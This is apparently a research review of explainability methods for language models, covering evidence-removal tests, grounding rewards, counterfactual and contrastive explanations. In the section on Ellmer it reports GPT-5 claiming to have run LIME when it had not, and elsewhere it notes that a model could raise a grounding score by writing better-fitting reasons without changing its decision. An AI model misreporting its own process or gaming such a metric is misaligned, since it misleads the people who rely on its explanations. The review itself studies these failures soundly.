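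| Model | Original accuracy | Annotated evidence cited at first | Accuracy kept after one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 70.1% | 45.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 66.7% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 65.2% | 33.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 69.4% | 56.2% | 32.2% |

Llama was initially right about 83.1% of claims. After the sentences it had cited were removed, it still gave the same correct verdict on about 46.7% of all claims (0.562 × 83.1).

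Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. At first, the models cited only 65–70% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, so about a third of the marked evidence remained after the first removal and could still justify some verdicts. By the fourth round, Gemini and Qwen kept almost none of their verdicts, which is more consistent with using the leftover evidence than with answering from memory. GPT-4o-mini kept 22% and Llama kept 32%. Memory is a more likely explanation for those verdicts, though both models may still have used the evidence when it was available.

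The researchers also found that as they removed evidence, Llama's internal state generally moved towards its state when given only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. They interpret this as a return to memory. But a prompt with fewer evidence sentences is more similar to a prompt with none, so some movement in that direction would be expected however the model reached its verdict.

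### Training on inputs with the evidence removed

Deng and colleagues propose a training method, REAL, that uses the removal test as a lesson. Each training claim appears twice. With all its sentences present, the model should give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence deleted, it should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The training loss adds the two parts:

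*L* = −log *P*(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log *P*("not enough information", no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

Redundant evidence is a problem here too, because if the annotators marked one supporting sentence and missed another, the second input still contains support and training would penalize a correct answer. To find missed evidence, REAL has three language models search the sentences and adds any sentence that at least two select.

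The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B, all trained only on FEVER. Climate-FEVER, which contains claims about climate change, tests whether the training carries over to another subject.

| Version | FEVER accuracy | Kept after one removal | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Kept after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.1% | 56.2% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89.3% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
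| Fine-tuning with the additional evidence | 96.1% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 92.3% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 74.9% | 4.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but much less sensitive to the loss of its evidence. Sensitivity may have fallen partly because Deng and colleagues excluded claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never showed the model a case in which it should abstain. REAL included such a case for every claim. Comparing REAL with fine-tuning on ordinary unanswerable claims would show how much of its advantage comes from removing the evidence and how much from having any examples of abstention.

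REAL still has a very large effect when evidence is removed, and the effect also appeared with a Qwen model and on two other datasets. But REAL is less accurate than fine-tuning when all the evidence is present. On Climate-FEVER, it scored 74.9%, almost ten points below either form of fine-tuning. On scientific and COVID-19 claims, it scored about two points below fine-tuning on the additional evidence. Deng and colleagues' claim that better grounding doesn't come at the expense of performance is true compared with the untrained model, but not compared with the fine-tuned ones.

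The loss is largest on Climate-FEVER, possibly because it supplies isolated sentences from different articles. A model that has learned to abstain without clear support may also abstain when it needs background knowledge to connect two sentences. A newsroom might prefer that the model abstain so that a journalist can check the sources, but a service that filters millions of posts might find abstentions impractical.

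### Rewarding consistency with the evidence

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, train a model without removing anything. Like OmicSync-R, their method turns a score for the text into a training reward, but here the reward also checks whether the answer is correct. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward for an answer is

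format + correctness + 2 × (*g* + 1) / 2

The format score is 1 if a program can parse the answer and 0 otherwise. The correctness score ranges from 0 to 1. For grounding, an entailment model compares the written reasoning with each section of the evidence. Each section's score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction, and the grounding score *g* is the one furthest from zero. If a diagnosis scores +0.6 against the physical examination and −0.8 against a scan report, *g* is −0.8, and grounding adds 0.2 out of a possible 2.

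Tamo and colleagues tested the method on heart diagnoses for intensive-care patients and on questions from the US bar examination. Llama-3.2-3B improved most on the medical task. Its F1 score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. Larger models gained less. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose from 31.0% to 38.0%.

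On the bar questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7% after training, well within the margin of error for a test set of 173 questions. Its reasoning changed more. The share of its correct answers that the evidence supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%, and correct answers whose reasoning contradicted the evidence fell from 12.8% to 4.3% of all answers.

The same entailment model supplied both the reward and these grounding scores, a weakness shared with the meme study, so Tamo and colleagues repeated the medical evaluation with a different entailment model. The gains were smaller. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share that were both wrong and contradicted fell by only 0.3 to 1.8. The researchers suggest that the second entailment model was less sensitive because it had no biomedical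 training. This is plausible, but the true size of the improvement remains uncertain.

The grounding reward made the model's reasoning better supported but slightly lowered its accuracy. When Tamo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with rewards for format and correctness alone, it reached an F1 of 57.5, three points higher than with the grounding reward, but its average grounding score was 0.56 instead of 0.77. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from rewarding correct answers.

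Tamo and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the share of correct answers whose reasoning the evidence supports, which is a measure of groundedness. A model could raise this score without changing how it chooses a diagnosis, by writing reasons that better fit the patient's file. A removal test could help detect this. If a diagnosis supposedly rests on a scan report and nothing else in the file points to it, deleting the report should at least make the model less confident.

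## Counterfactual explanations tested by running the model again

Deleting a scan report from the input can show whether the model's diagnosis depends on it. A counterfactual explanation goes further and states what change to the input would have flipped the output. Anyone who can run the model can check this by making the change and running it again.

### Measuring validity and minimality

Let *f* be the explained model, *x* the actual input and *x′* the changed input. The counterfactual is valid if

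*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

When there are more than two possible outputs, a stricter definition requires *f*(*x′*) to be the output that the explanation promised. A valid counterfactual is minimal if no other valid input is closer to *x*, so minimality depends on how one measures distance. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, use *Gower's distance*. For numerical inputs, it is

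*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / (range of input *k*)

where *p* is the number of inputs. The result lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (every input moves from one end of its range to the other). The *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual is its own distance from *x* minus the distance of the nearest valid input.

In the loan case, suppose terms run from 12 to 72 months in steps of six, balances from €0 to €3,000 in steps of €50, and missed payments from 0 to 6. That gives 4,697 possible applications, and the lender can run the classifier on all of them to find the nearest one that it would approve. With invented scores, three proposals for the refused applicant (48 months, €150, no missed payments) might come out as follows:

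| Proposed change | New score | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months and a balance of €1,950 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Valid but excessive, with an excess distance of 0.30 |
| 30 months | 0.48 | 0.10 | Valid and minimal |
| 36 months | 0.54 | 0.07 | Invalid |

Shortening the term by 18 months changes it by 18/60 of its range, and dividing that by three, the number of inputs, gives 0.10. An applicant who reapplies for 36 months will be refused again. One who follows the advice in the top row will get the loan, but will first have to save €1,800 that the classifier didn't require.

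A different distance measure could pick a different minimal change. Gower's distance counts six months of the term as equal to €300 in the account, though the applicant may find the €300 much easier. It also treats missed payments as adjustable, although the applicant can't undo them. Even the minimal counterfactual describes only how the classifier behaves near this application. It doesn't show how much the low balance contributed to the 0.70.

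### Three ways to find a counterfactual

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer invents the change | Nothing | One call to the explainer |
| A search over the explained model finds the change and the explainer words it | The change is valid, and also minimal if the search is exhaustive. The wording can still be wrong. | Up to thousands of runs of the explained model |
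| The explainer proposes changes and the explained model checks them | Any change that passes is valid, but it may not be minimal, and there may be none | One call to each model per attempt |

Nobody reran the clustering model to answer *OmicSync*'s counterfactual prompt, so Llama's answers were guesses. Running a small classifier like the lender's thousands of times takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to rely on an explainer's guesses. Compute becomes a concern when the model being explained is itself a large language model.

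The editing loop in *iFlip* uses the propose-and-check method and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes, because further editing can make a valid counterfactual invalid again. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles for a small text classifier, a single attempt succeeded 41.6% of the time. With the explainer's own written criticism as feedback, the loop succeeded 90.0% of the time, but the edited articles were less similar to the originals (0.53 against 0.71, where 1 means identical in meaning). On movie reviews, the loop raised the success rate from 92.4% to 99.6%, and its edits were slightly closer to the originals than those from a single attempt.

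The check has to use the model that the explanation is about. The money-laundering triage system checked edits with separate rules or a scoring model, so the share of edits that passed doesn't show what its language model would have done.

### Asking models for the smallest change

Mayne and colleagues studied language models that explain their own predictions. They built three tasks small enough to map completely:

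- whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education (1,920 possible inputs)
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

Seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first gave a prediction for every input. These predictions didn't need to be correct, because they were used only to record each model's decision boundary, which is exactly where its answer changes. The researchers then asked each model to change each input so that the model would have given the other answer, and looked up its earlier prediction for the changed version. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest such change and supplied the formula for Gower's distance to measure it.

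| Task | Validity, any change | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.14% | 0.13 | 36.30% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

These are averages over the seven models. The high validity in the second column is very little evidence that the models can predict their own answers. When o3 had to change a house so that o3 would price it above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone can guess that a model will call that house expensive. A two-line program that changed every cheap house to the largest one, and every expensive house to the smallest, would probably score close to 100% without any information about where o3's boundary lies.

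Asking for the smallest change removes this easy strategy, and most of the answers then stop short of the boundary. The excess distances in the last column cover only valid changes, so they can be small even for a model that always makes tiny edits and succeeds only when the original input is already near the boundary. A better measure is how often a model found the nearest valid input. The average was 2.9% when any change would do and 14.9% when the prompt asked for the smallest, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

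With Llama 3.3 70B, the trade-off between validity and minimality persisted under three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each prompt. The models' general ability made no clear difference. o3 did best on house prices, with 40.3% of its smallest changes valid, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o3 on income (67.1% against 49.6%). All seven models are well behind the current frontier, so newer models may have higher rates.

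Medical questions produced a similar result. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had six models answer 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, then make the smallest realistic change to each case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In one success, MedGemma doubled the weight of a 50 kg patient in a question about heparin dosage, and the answer went from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

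A distilled DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, but only 10.0% of its counterfactuals were valid. Of all the failures, 57.3% left the answer unchanged and 26.0% changed more of the case than necessary. Some target answers may have been impossible to reach, because the study used the first option that differed from the model's own answer. In the heparin question, for example, the option "30 units" would be correct only for a patient who weighed 1 kg. Language models, mostly GPT-4o mini, judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

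### Keeping the earlier conversation in context

Mayne and colleagues took their predictions from separate sessions. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured how much this matters by checking each counterfactual twice, once in a fresh session and once with the original answer and the request for a counterfactual still in context. They tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets.

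One task used school math problems. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a care package, then had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a fresh session.

The table gives validity in a fresh session, followed by validity with the conversation in context.

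| Model | Mathematics | Income | Yes-or-no decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% / 61% | 67% / 99% | 90% / 77% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% / 86% | 53% / 99% | 84% / 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 3% / 54% | 34% / 50% | 84% / 66% |

The large gains in mathematics don't show better self-knowledge, because with the conversation in context the model can see which answer the revised problem was supposed to have and repeat it. For decisions about people, two of the three models did worse with the conversation present, perhaps because they stuck to their original decision. In both cases the earlier text affects an answer that should depend only on the revised input. A lender that scores each new application separately needs the figure from the fresh session.

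Many of the failures behind the low mathematics scores probably reflect bad arithmetic. The models had to give the answer without writing out any steps, and to hit 25 exactly they had to work backwards from the result.

### Edits guided by a rationale

One way to try to improve a counterfactual is to have the model first list the words that caused its answer (the rationale) and then change only those words. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues got mixed results with this method. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 47% on decisions about people, but raised Mistral 7B's from 58% to 86% on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

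Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues studied the same idea in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), using ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified movie reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each text to change their own answer. Kalyvas and colleagues call the share of edits that succeed "faithfulness", which this report calls validity.

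Validity rose by about 12 percentage points, on average, with each doubling in model size. Most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters. With the basic prompt, Llama's validity on movie reviews was 3% at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. Mayne and colleagues tested nothing smaller than 27 billion, which may be why they saw no clear effect of ability. Small, valid edits are also easier to make to movie reviews than to house-price examples. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes few letters but reverses the meaning, so the model doesn't need to know how much praise would be just enough to change its answer.

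The next table compares the basic prompt with the rationale-guided one on movie reviews. Closeness is 1 if the edited text is identical to the original. The last column gives the share of edits made to words that human annotators marked as evidence.

| Model | Validity (basic / guided) | Closeness (basic / guided) | Edits on human-marked evidence (basic / guided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.9% / 93.5% | 0.70 / 0.86 | 35.9% / 46.2% |
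| Llama 70B | 82.4% / 89.4% | 0.88 / 0.92 | 43.9% / 58.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% / 82.4% | 0.74 / 0.90 | 42.5% / 60.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% / 82.9% | 0.78 / 0.89 | 54.3% / 59.8% |

Guided edits were usually smaller and more like the ones a person would make. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that they were also less faithful, but their results support this only for some models. Guidance lowered validity for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, guidance raised validity over the basic prompt in 11 and lowered it in nine. A prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit produced the highest validity in 12 of the 20.

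Even so, the Qwen results are a reason for caution about adding structure. The guided prompt limits the edits to a short list of words that look like evidence, so the edits are smaller and match the annotators' choices more often. Both effects can occur even if the list is wrong about what drove the model's answer. The list is another self-explanation, but the guided prompt uses it as if it were a measurement. A reader comparing the two sets of edits from Qwen 72B would probably prefer the guided ones, although they fail almost three times as often.

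Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that such rationales reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. Smaller edits may also fail more often because of their size, even if the model picked the right words. Comparing edits limited to the listed words with edits of the same size to other words would help distinguish these explanations.

### Ellmer uses self-explanations to narrow a search

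A list of this kind can still be useful as a guess to test. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Each model gave its decision, a score for each field, and a changed pair of records that should reverse the decision.

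When the models changed whole fields, average validity ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. Methods that searched by rerunning the model scored from 0.82 to 1.00, and one of them, Certa, scored 1.00 on every dataset with every model.

Certa's perfect score follows from its procedure. Suppose the model predicts that records *u* and *v* don't match. Certa looks for a third record, *w*, that the model does match with *v*, then copies fields from *w* into *u* until the prediction flips. Copying every field would turn *u* into *w*, which the model already matches with *v*, so the search can't fail once it has found a suitable *w*. Teofili and colleagues don't report how large the changes are, so the 1.00, like the 97.14% on income, doesn't show that the changes are minimal.

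Searching is expensive because every attempt is a call to a language model. Ellmer, the method that Teofili and colleagues propose, reduces the number of attempts in three steps:

1. The model explains its decision under three different prompts.
2. Ellmer collects the highest-scoring fields from each explanation and keeps those that appear most often. By default, it keeps half of the fields. If their combined score is too low, it adds more.
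3. Certa or another search method runs as usual, but may change only those fields.

Eight fields give 255 possible combinations to change, while four give only 15. The version of Ellmer built on Certa also had a validity of 1.00 throughout. On a separate test of feature scores, which measures how quickly accuracy drops as the highest-scoring features are removed, it came within 0.01 of Certa on average. The reported reduction in tokens is one to two orders of magnitude in the results section, but only "up to an order of magnitude" in the abstract. Self-explanations alone still used the fewest tokens.

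Ellmer can therefore use an unreliable self-explanation without passing its errors on to the reader. If the list contains an irrelevant field, the search wastes some calls. If the list leaves out an important field, the search may miss the smallest change, but rerunning the model must still confirm any change the search finds.

The models' accounts of how they had produced their explanations were less reliable than the explanations themselves. When Teofili and colleagues asked, GPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave LIME's formulas, although LIME would have required many reruns that never took place. In several other replies, it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a simple rule of thumb and wrote that it had not run the full algorithm.

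### Putting a counterfactual into words

After a search has found a valid change, the explainer still has to describe it correctly. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) splits this job between two small language models. The model being explained is a decision tree that predicts either income or survival on the Titanic. The search library DiCE finds a changed version of a record that gets the opposite prediction. One language model then writes three separate drafts explaining the difference, and the other compares the drafts and merges them into a final text. Both language models were trained on the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model.

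The table gives the share of texts that came with a fully correct list of the changed features and their values.

| System | Income | Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| 32B model, one text | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5B model, one text | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| 3B model, one text | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Three 0.5B drafts merged by the 3B model | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Three 3B drafts merged by the 3B model | 99.5% | 73.7% |

On the income data, the 3B model did as well with a single text as it did by merging drafts, so the gap between 48.5% and 98.0% is weak evidence for drafting. The Titanic results are better evidence, because there the 3B model improved from 62.5% to 73.7% when it merged three of its own drafts. Merging 0.5B drafts with a 3B model also used 62% less energy per explanation than using the 32B model.

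These scores compare a structured list that accompanies the text with the two records in the prompt, but they don't cover the reasons in the prose. In one example, the search changed a divorced, white, blue-collar worker into a married, white-collar worker of another race, and the tree's prediction went from low to high income. One draft gave "older age" as a reason, although the man was 33 in both records, and the merging model caught the error. Its output then ranked the new job as the main cause, with marriage second and race probably minor.

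The two records can't support that ranking because they show only that the three changes together flip the prediction, not which of them were needed. The merging model based the ranking on general knowledge about jobs and income. Running the tree on the six partial combinations, such as the new job alone, would have shown which changes were needed and taken very little compute. If the new job was enough, the original counterfactual wasn't minimal and didn't need to include race.

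### Weak search or weak self-knowledge?

A model that understands its own decisions fairly well might still fail to find a small valid change, because finding one requires comparing many candidates, calculating distances and locating a threshold precisely. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and correctly reports that the low balance counted most, but then claims that €400 would have been enough when the real threshold is €1,050. The €400 figure would mislead the applicant, whatever caused the error, but it doesn't make the statement about the balance false.

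Mayne and colleagues examined several possible causes of these failures. The boundary was stable, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid changes on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic could explain some failures in weaker models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58–72% of the time. It can't explain much of o3's failure, because o3 picked the right house every time.

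Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In them, the model calculated distances correctly but wrote as if the boundary belonged to another model, and never addressed what its own answer would be. When it was instructed to predict its own answer for at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%. Its predictions were often wrong, though the researchers didn't measure how often.

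This evidence points towards poor self-prediction but doesn't rule out weak search, because choosing among four houses is much easier than searching 1,600. An experiment with three conditions could separate the two:

- *Prediction without search.* The model receives candidates already sorted by distance, and only has to state what it would answer for each one in a fresh session. If it does this well but can't produce a minimal counterfactual unaided, the problem is search or arithmetic.
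- *Search without prediction.* The model chooses its own candidates and sees the actual answer that a fresh copy of itself gives. Any remaining failures come from poor search.
- *Another model as predictor.* A different model of similar ability predicts the same answers. If it does equally well, accurate predictions don't show special self-knowledge, since general knowledge about houses or patients would be enough.

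Mayne and colleagues already have the models' answers for every input, so the prediction condition would need little new data.

Related studies suggest that self-prediction is often weak. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with actual behaviour, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models were predicting overall rates, which is a different task from predicting their answer about a particular house.

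Training can help, but researchers disagree about why. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and both got much better. A model trained on the same data about the *other* model did equally well, so the improvement seems to come from the data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models did predict themselves better than other models could. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that, after training, a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour that the training data didn't include. (Changed inputs have a further use in scoring other kinds of explanation, for which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes them from real datasets.)

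*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets models send altered prompts to their own API, so they don't need to predict how they would answer. On the house-price task, a model whose estimate only rises with floor area could find its threshold among the 20 possible sizes in at most five runs by halving the range each time.

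## Contrastive explanations: why this answer rather than that one

A contrastive explanation compares the model's actual output (the fact) with an alternative output (the foil) for the same input, whereas a counterfactual changes the input. For example, the loan applicant might ask why the lender refused the application rather than referring it to a loan officer.

### The alternative behind a question

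Most people who ask "why" don't state the foil. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that the same cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why the famine happened in India rather than in a neighbouring country that had the same drought.

Lipton takes another example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis went to Monash partly because he had good friends there, but he had good friends in Oxford too, so this doesn't explain the choice. The invitation from Monash does, provided Oxford hadn't also invited him. Lipton concludes that the answer should cite a cause of the fact with no counterpart for the foil. He leaves open how to handle several differences, some of which may favour the foil.

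Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on how people explain things and concludes that perhaps its most important lesson for AI is that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Such an explanation can be much shorter than a full one. Six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", although beetles have other defining features.

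Some contrasts involve two cases instead of two outputs. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?" needs a comparison of two applications. The method below compares two outputs for one application, so it would not explain why the two decisions differed.

### Subtracting one set of SHAP values from another

A classifier with several possible outputs has a separate set of SHAP values for each one. Each set adds up to that output's score minus its average score (*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, 2026). Subtracting the foil's values from the fact's therefore accounts for the gap between the two scores:

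score(fact) − score(foil) = [base(fact) − base(foil)] + Σₖ [*φ*ₖ(fact) − *φ*ₖ(foil)]

Here *φ*ₖ is the SHAP value of feature *k*, and the base is the average score. *Shapley in Context* (2026) notes that, because Shapley values are linear, each difference is also the value the feature would get from explaining the gap directly.

Suppose the lender's classifier now has three outputs and chooses the one with the highest probability. With invented numbers for the same applicant:

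| | Refuse | Refer | Approve | Refuse minus refer | Refuse minus approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| 48-month term | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.36 | **0.00** | +0.54 |
| €150 balance | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 | **+0.15** | +0.21 |
| No missed payments | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Score | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The loan term has the largest SHAP value for refusal, so an ordinary explanation would mention it first. But it raised the referral score by just as much, so the low balance explains why the lender refused rather than referred. If the foil is approval instead of referral, the loan term comes first again.

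Subtracting probabilities can mislead because the three must add up to 1, so a change in one can alter the gap between the other two without altering their ratio. If a change made approval so likely that the other two probabilities halved, the gap between refusal and referral would shrink from 0.15 to 0.075, although refusal would still be 1.42 times as likely as referral. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to separate per-class values for this reason and explain the whole distribution at once. A simpler remedy is to compute SHAP values on the logits, since the difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

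The explainer needs the values for both outputs. An early method, from *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), used both sets to answer "Why P not Q?". *OmicSync*'s contrastive prompt gave the runner-up region's name and share but no features that favoured it, so Llama could not subtract one region's values from the other's.

### Why a language model chose one word over another

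A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and many factors affect the choice. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most weight to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

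Their method takes the gradient of the difference between two scores. If *q* is the model's score for a word and *x*ᵢ is the vector that represents input word *i*, then

*g*ᵢ = ∇ₓᵢ [*q*(barking) − *q*(crying)]

measures how the gap responds to small changes in that vector. Multiplying *g*ᵢ by *x*ᵢ (a dot product) gives the word a positive or negative weight. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" favours "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. A slower version deletes each word in turn and measures how the gap changes.

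To test whether contrastive explanations help people, Yin and Neubig asked ten machine-learning graduate students a total of 4,000 questions about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. GPT-2 was right in half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by choosing the correct word.

| Explanation shown | Students' accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
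| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Word deletion | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive word deletion | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions raised students' accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, and when GPT-2 was wrong, the students were still close to guessing. For word deletion, the share of explanations that students rated useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did.

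*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. In one case, the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma even though the user had forbidden them. Comparing the comma with the word "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas it did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

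Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if swapping it in put the model back on a correct path. Only 17–41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a suitable pair of tokens. Among those, most failures in coding, instruction-following and agent tasks left visible signs in the input weights, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. People judged these signs by reading heat maps, which partly tests how plausible the signs look. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence, since masking an average of about two of the highest-weighted tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error.

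Gradients can also give wrong predictions in current models that use a *mixture of experts*, where each layer selects a few sub-networks for each token. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the selected experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 and measured the change in the gap between two answers. Predictions based on gradients and second derivatives missed part of the effect because a replacement could cause later layers to select different experts. When they held those later selections fixed, the average error on Qwen fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 logits, while 91% of the effect remained. They changed the model's internals, so the result doesn't measure the error in weights on input words. Their improved predictor currently takes more computation than running the altered model, which gives the exact change.

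### Swapping the fact and the foil in a text

In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had language models write contrasts as sentences. In one puzzle, someone has peanuts and raisins, wants a sweeter snack, and eats one of them. An explainer model fills in a template such as "P are _ while Q are _" to produce "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". A second model, GPT2-XL, reads the puzzle and the sentence and chooses an answer.

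The explanation comes before the answer here, so the researchers could alter it and see whether the answer changed. They swapped the fact and the foil, which in this example gives "Raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". A model that relies on the contrast should tend to choose peanuts. The table gives GPT2-XL's accuracy, without task-specific training, when given explanations from an 11-billion-parameter model.

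| Explanation | Pronoun and fill-in puzzles (Winogrande) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Contrastive | 60.3% | 73.4% |
| Contrastive, with fact and foil swapped | 57.6% | 69.5% |

Swapping lowered accuracy, so GPT2-XL used the direction of the contrast to some extent. But a reversed explanation was still better than none. It kept about half of the gain on Winogrande and nearly two-thirds on PIQA, so much of the benefit probably came from the explanation's vocabulary or topic. Some swaps also made little sense. In a sample of explanations, human judges thought the reversed text made the other answer more likely in only 67% of Winogrande cases and 59% of PIQA cases.

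A second test replaced the names of the fact and the foil with placeholders. A trained version of the system scored 63.2% on Winogrande when the names were hidden from both the explainer and the second model, 70.4% when they were hidden only from the second model, and 79.1% when nothing was hidden. The explanations therefore contained useful information, and the second model could use it when it had little other information. It may have relied on the explanations less when it had the names.

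### Three ways a contrast can fail

An explanation can address the wrong foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton answered "because that's where the money is", which explains why he chose banks over other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people and language models guess the foil. In one story Sally opens a window, and the question "Why did Sally open the window?" could mean "rather than Frank", "rather than leaving it closed" or "rather than turning on the air conditioning". People's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with what a separate group thought could have happened instead. GPT-5.2 matched people's most common choice in 10 of 15 stories and Llama 3.1 70B in 12. Two 7-billion-parameter models matched it in 6 and 5, about what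 guessing would give. The models had to reply with a single letter, and might do better with room to reason.

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that users may need to state the foil. The lender could ask which alternative the applicant has in mind, store it in the record, and have a program reject any letter that names a different one. If the lender instead chose the runner-up automatically, as *OmicSync* does, the foil would be referral, although most applicants probably want to know why they didn't get the loan.

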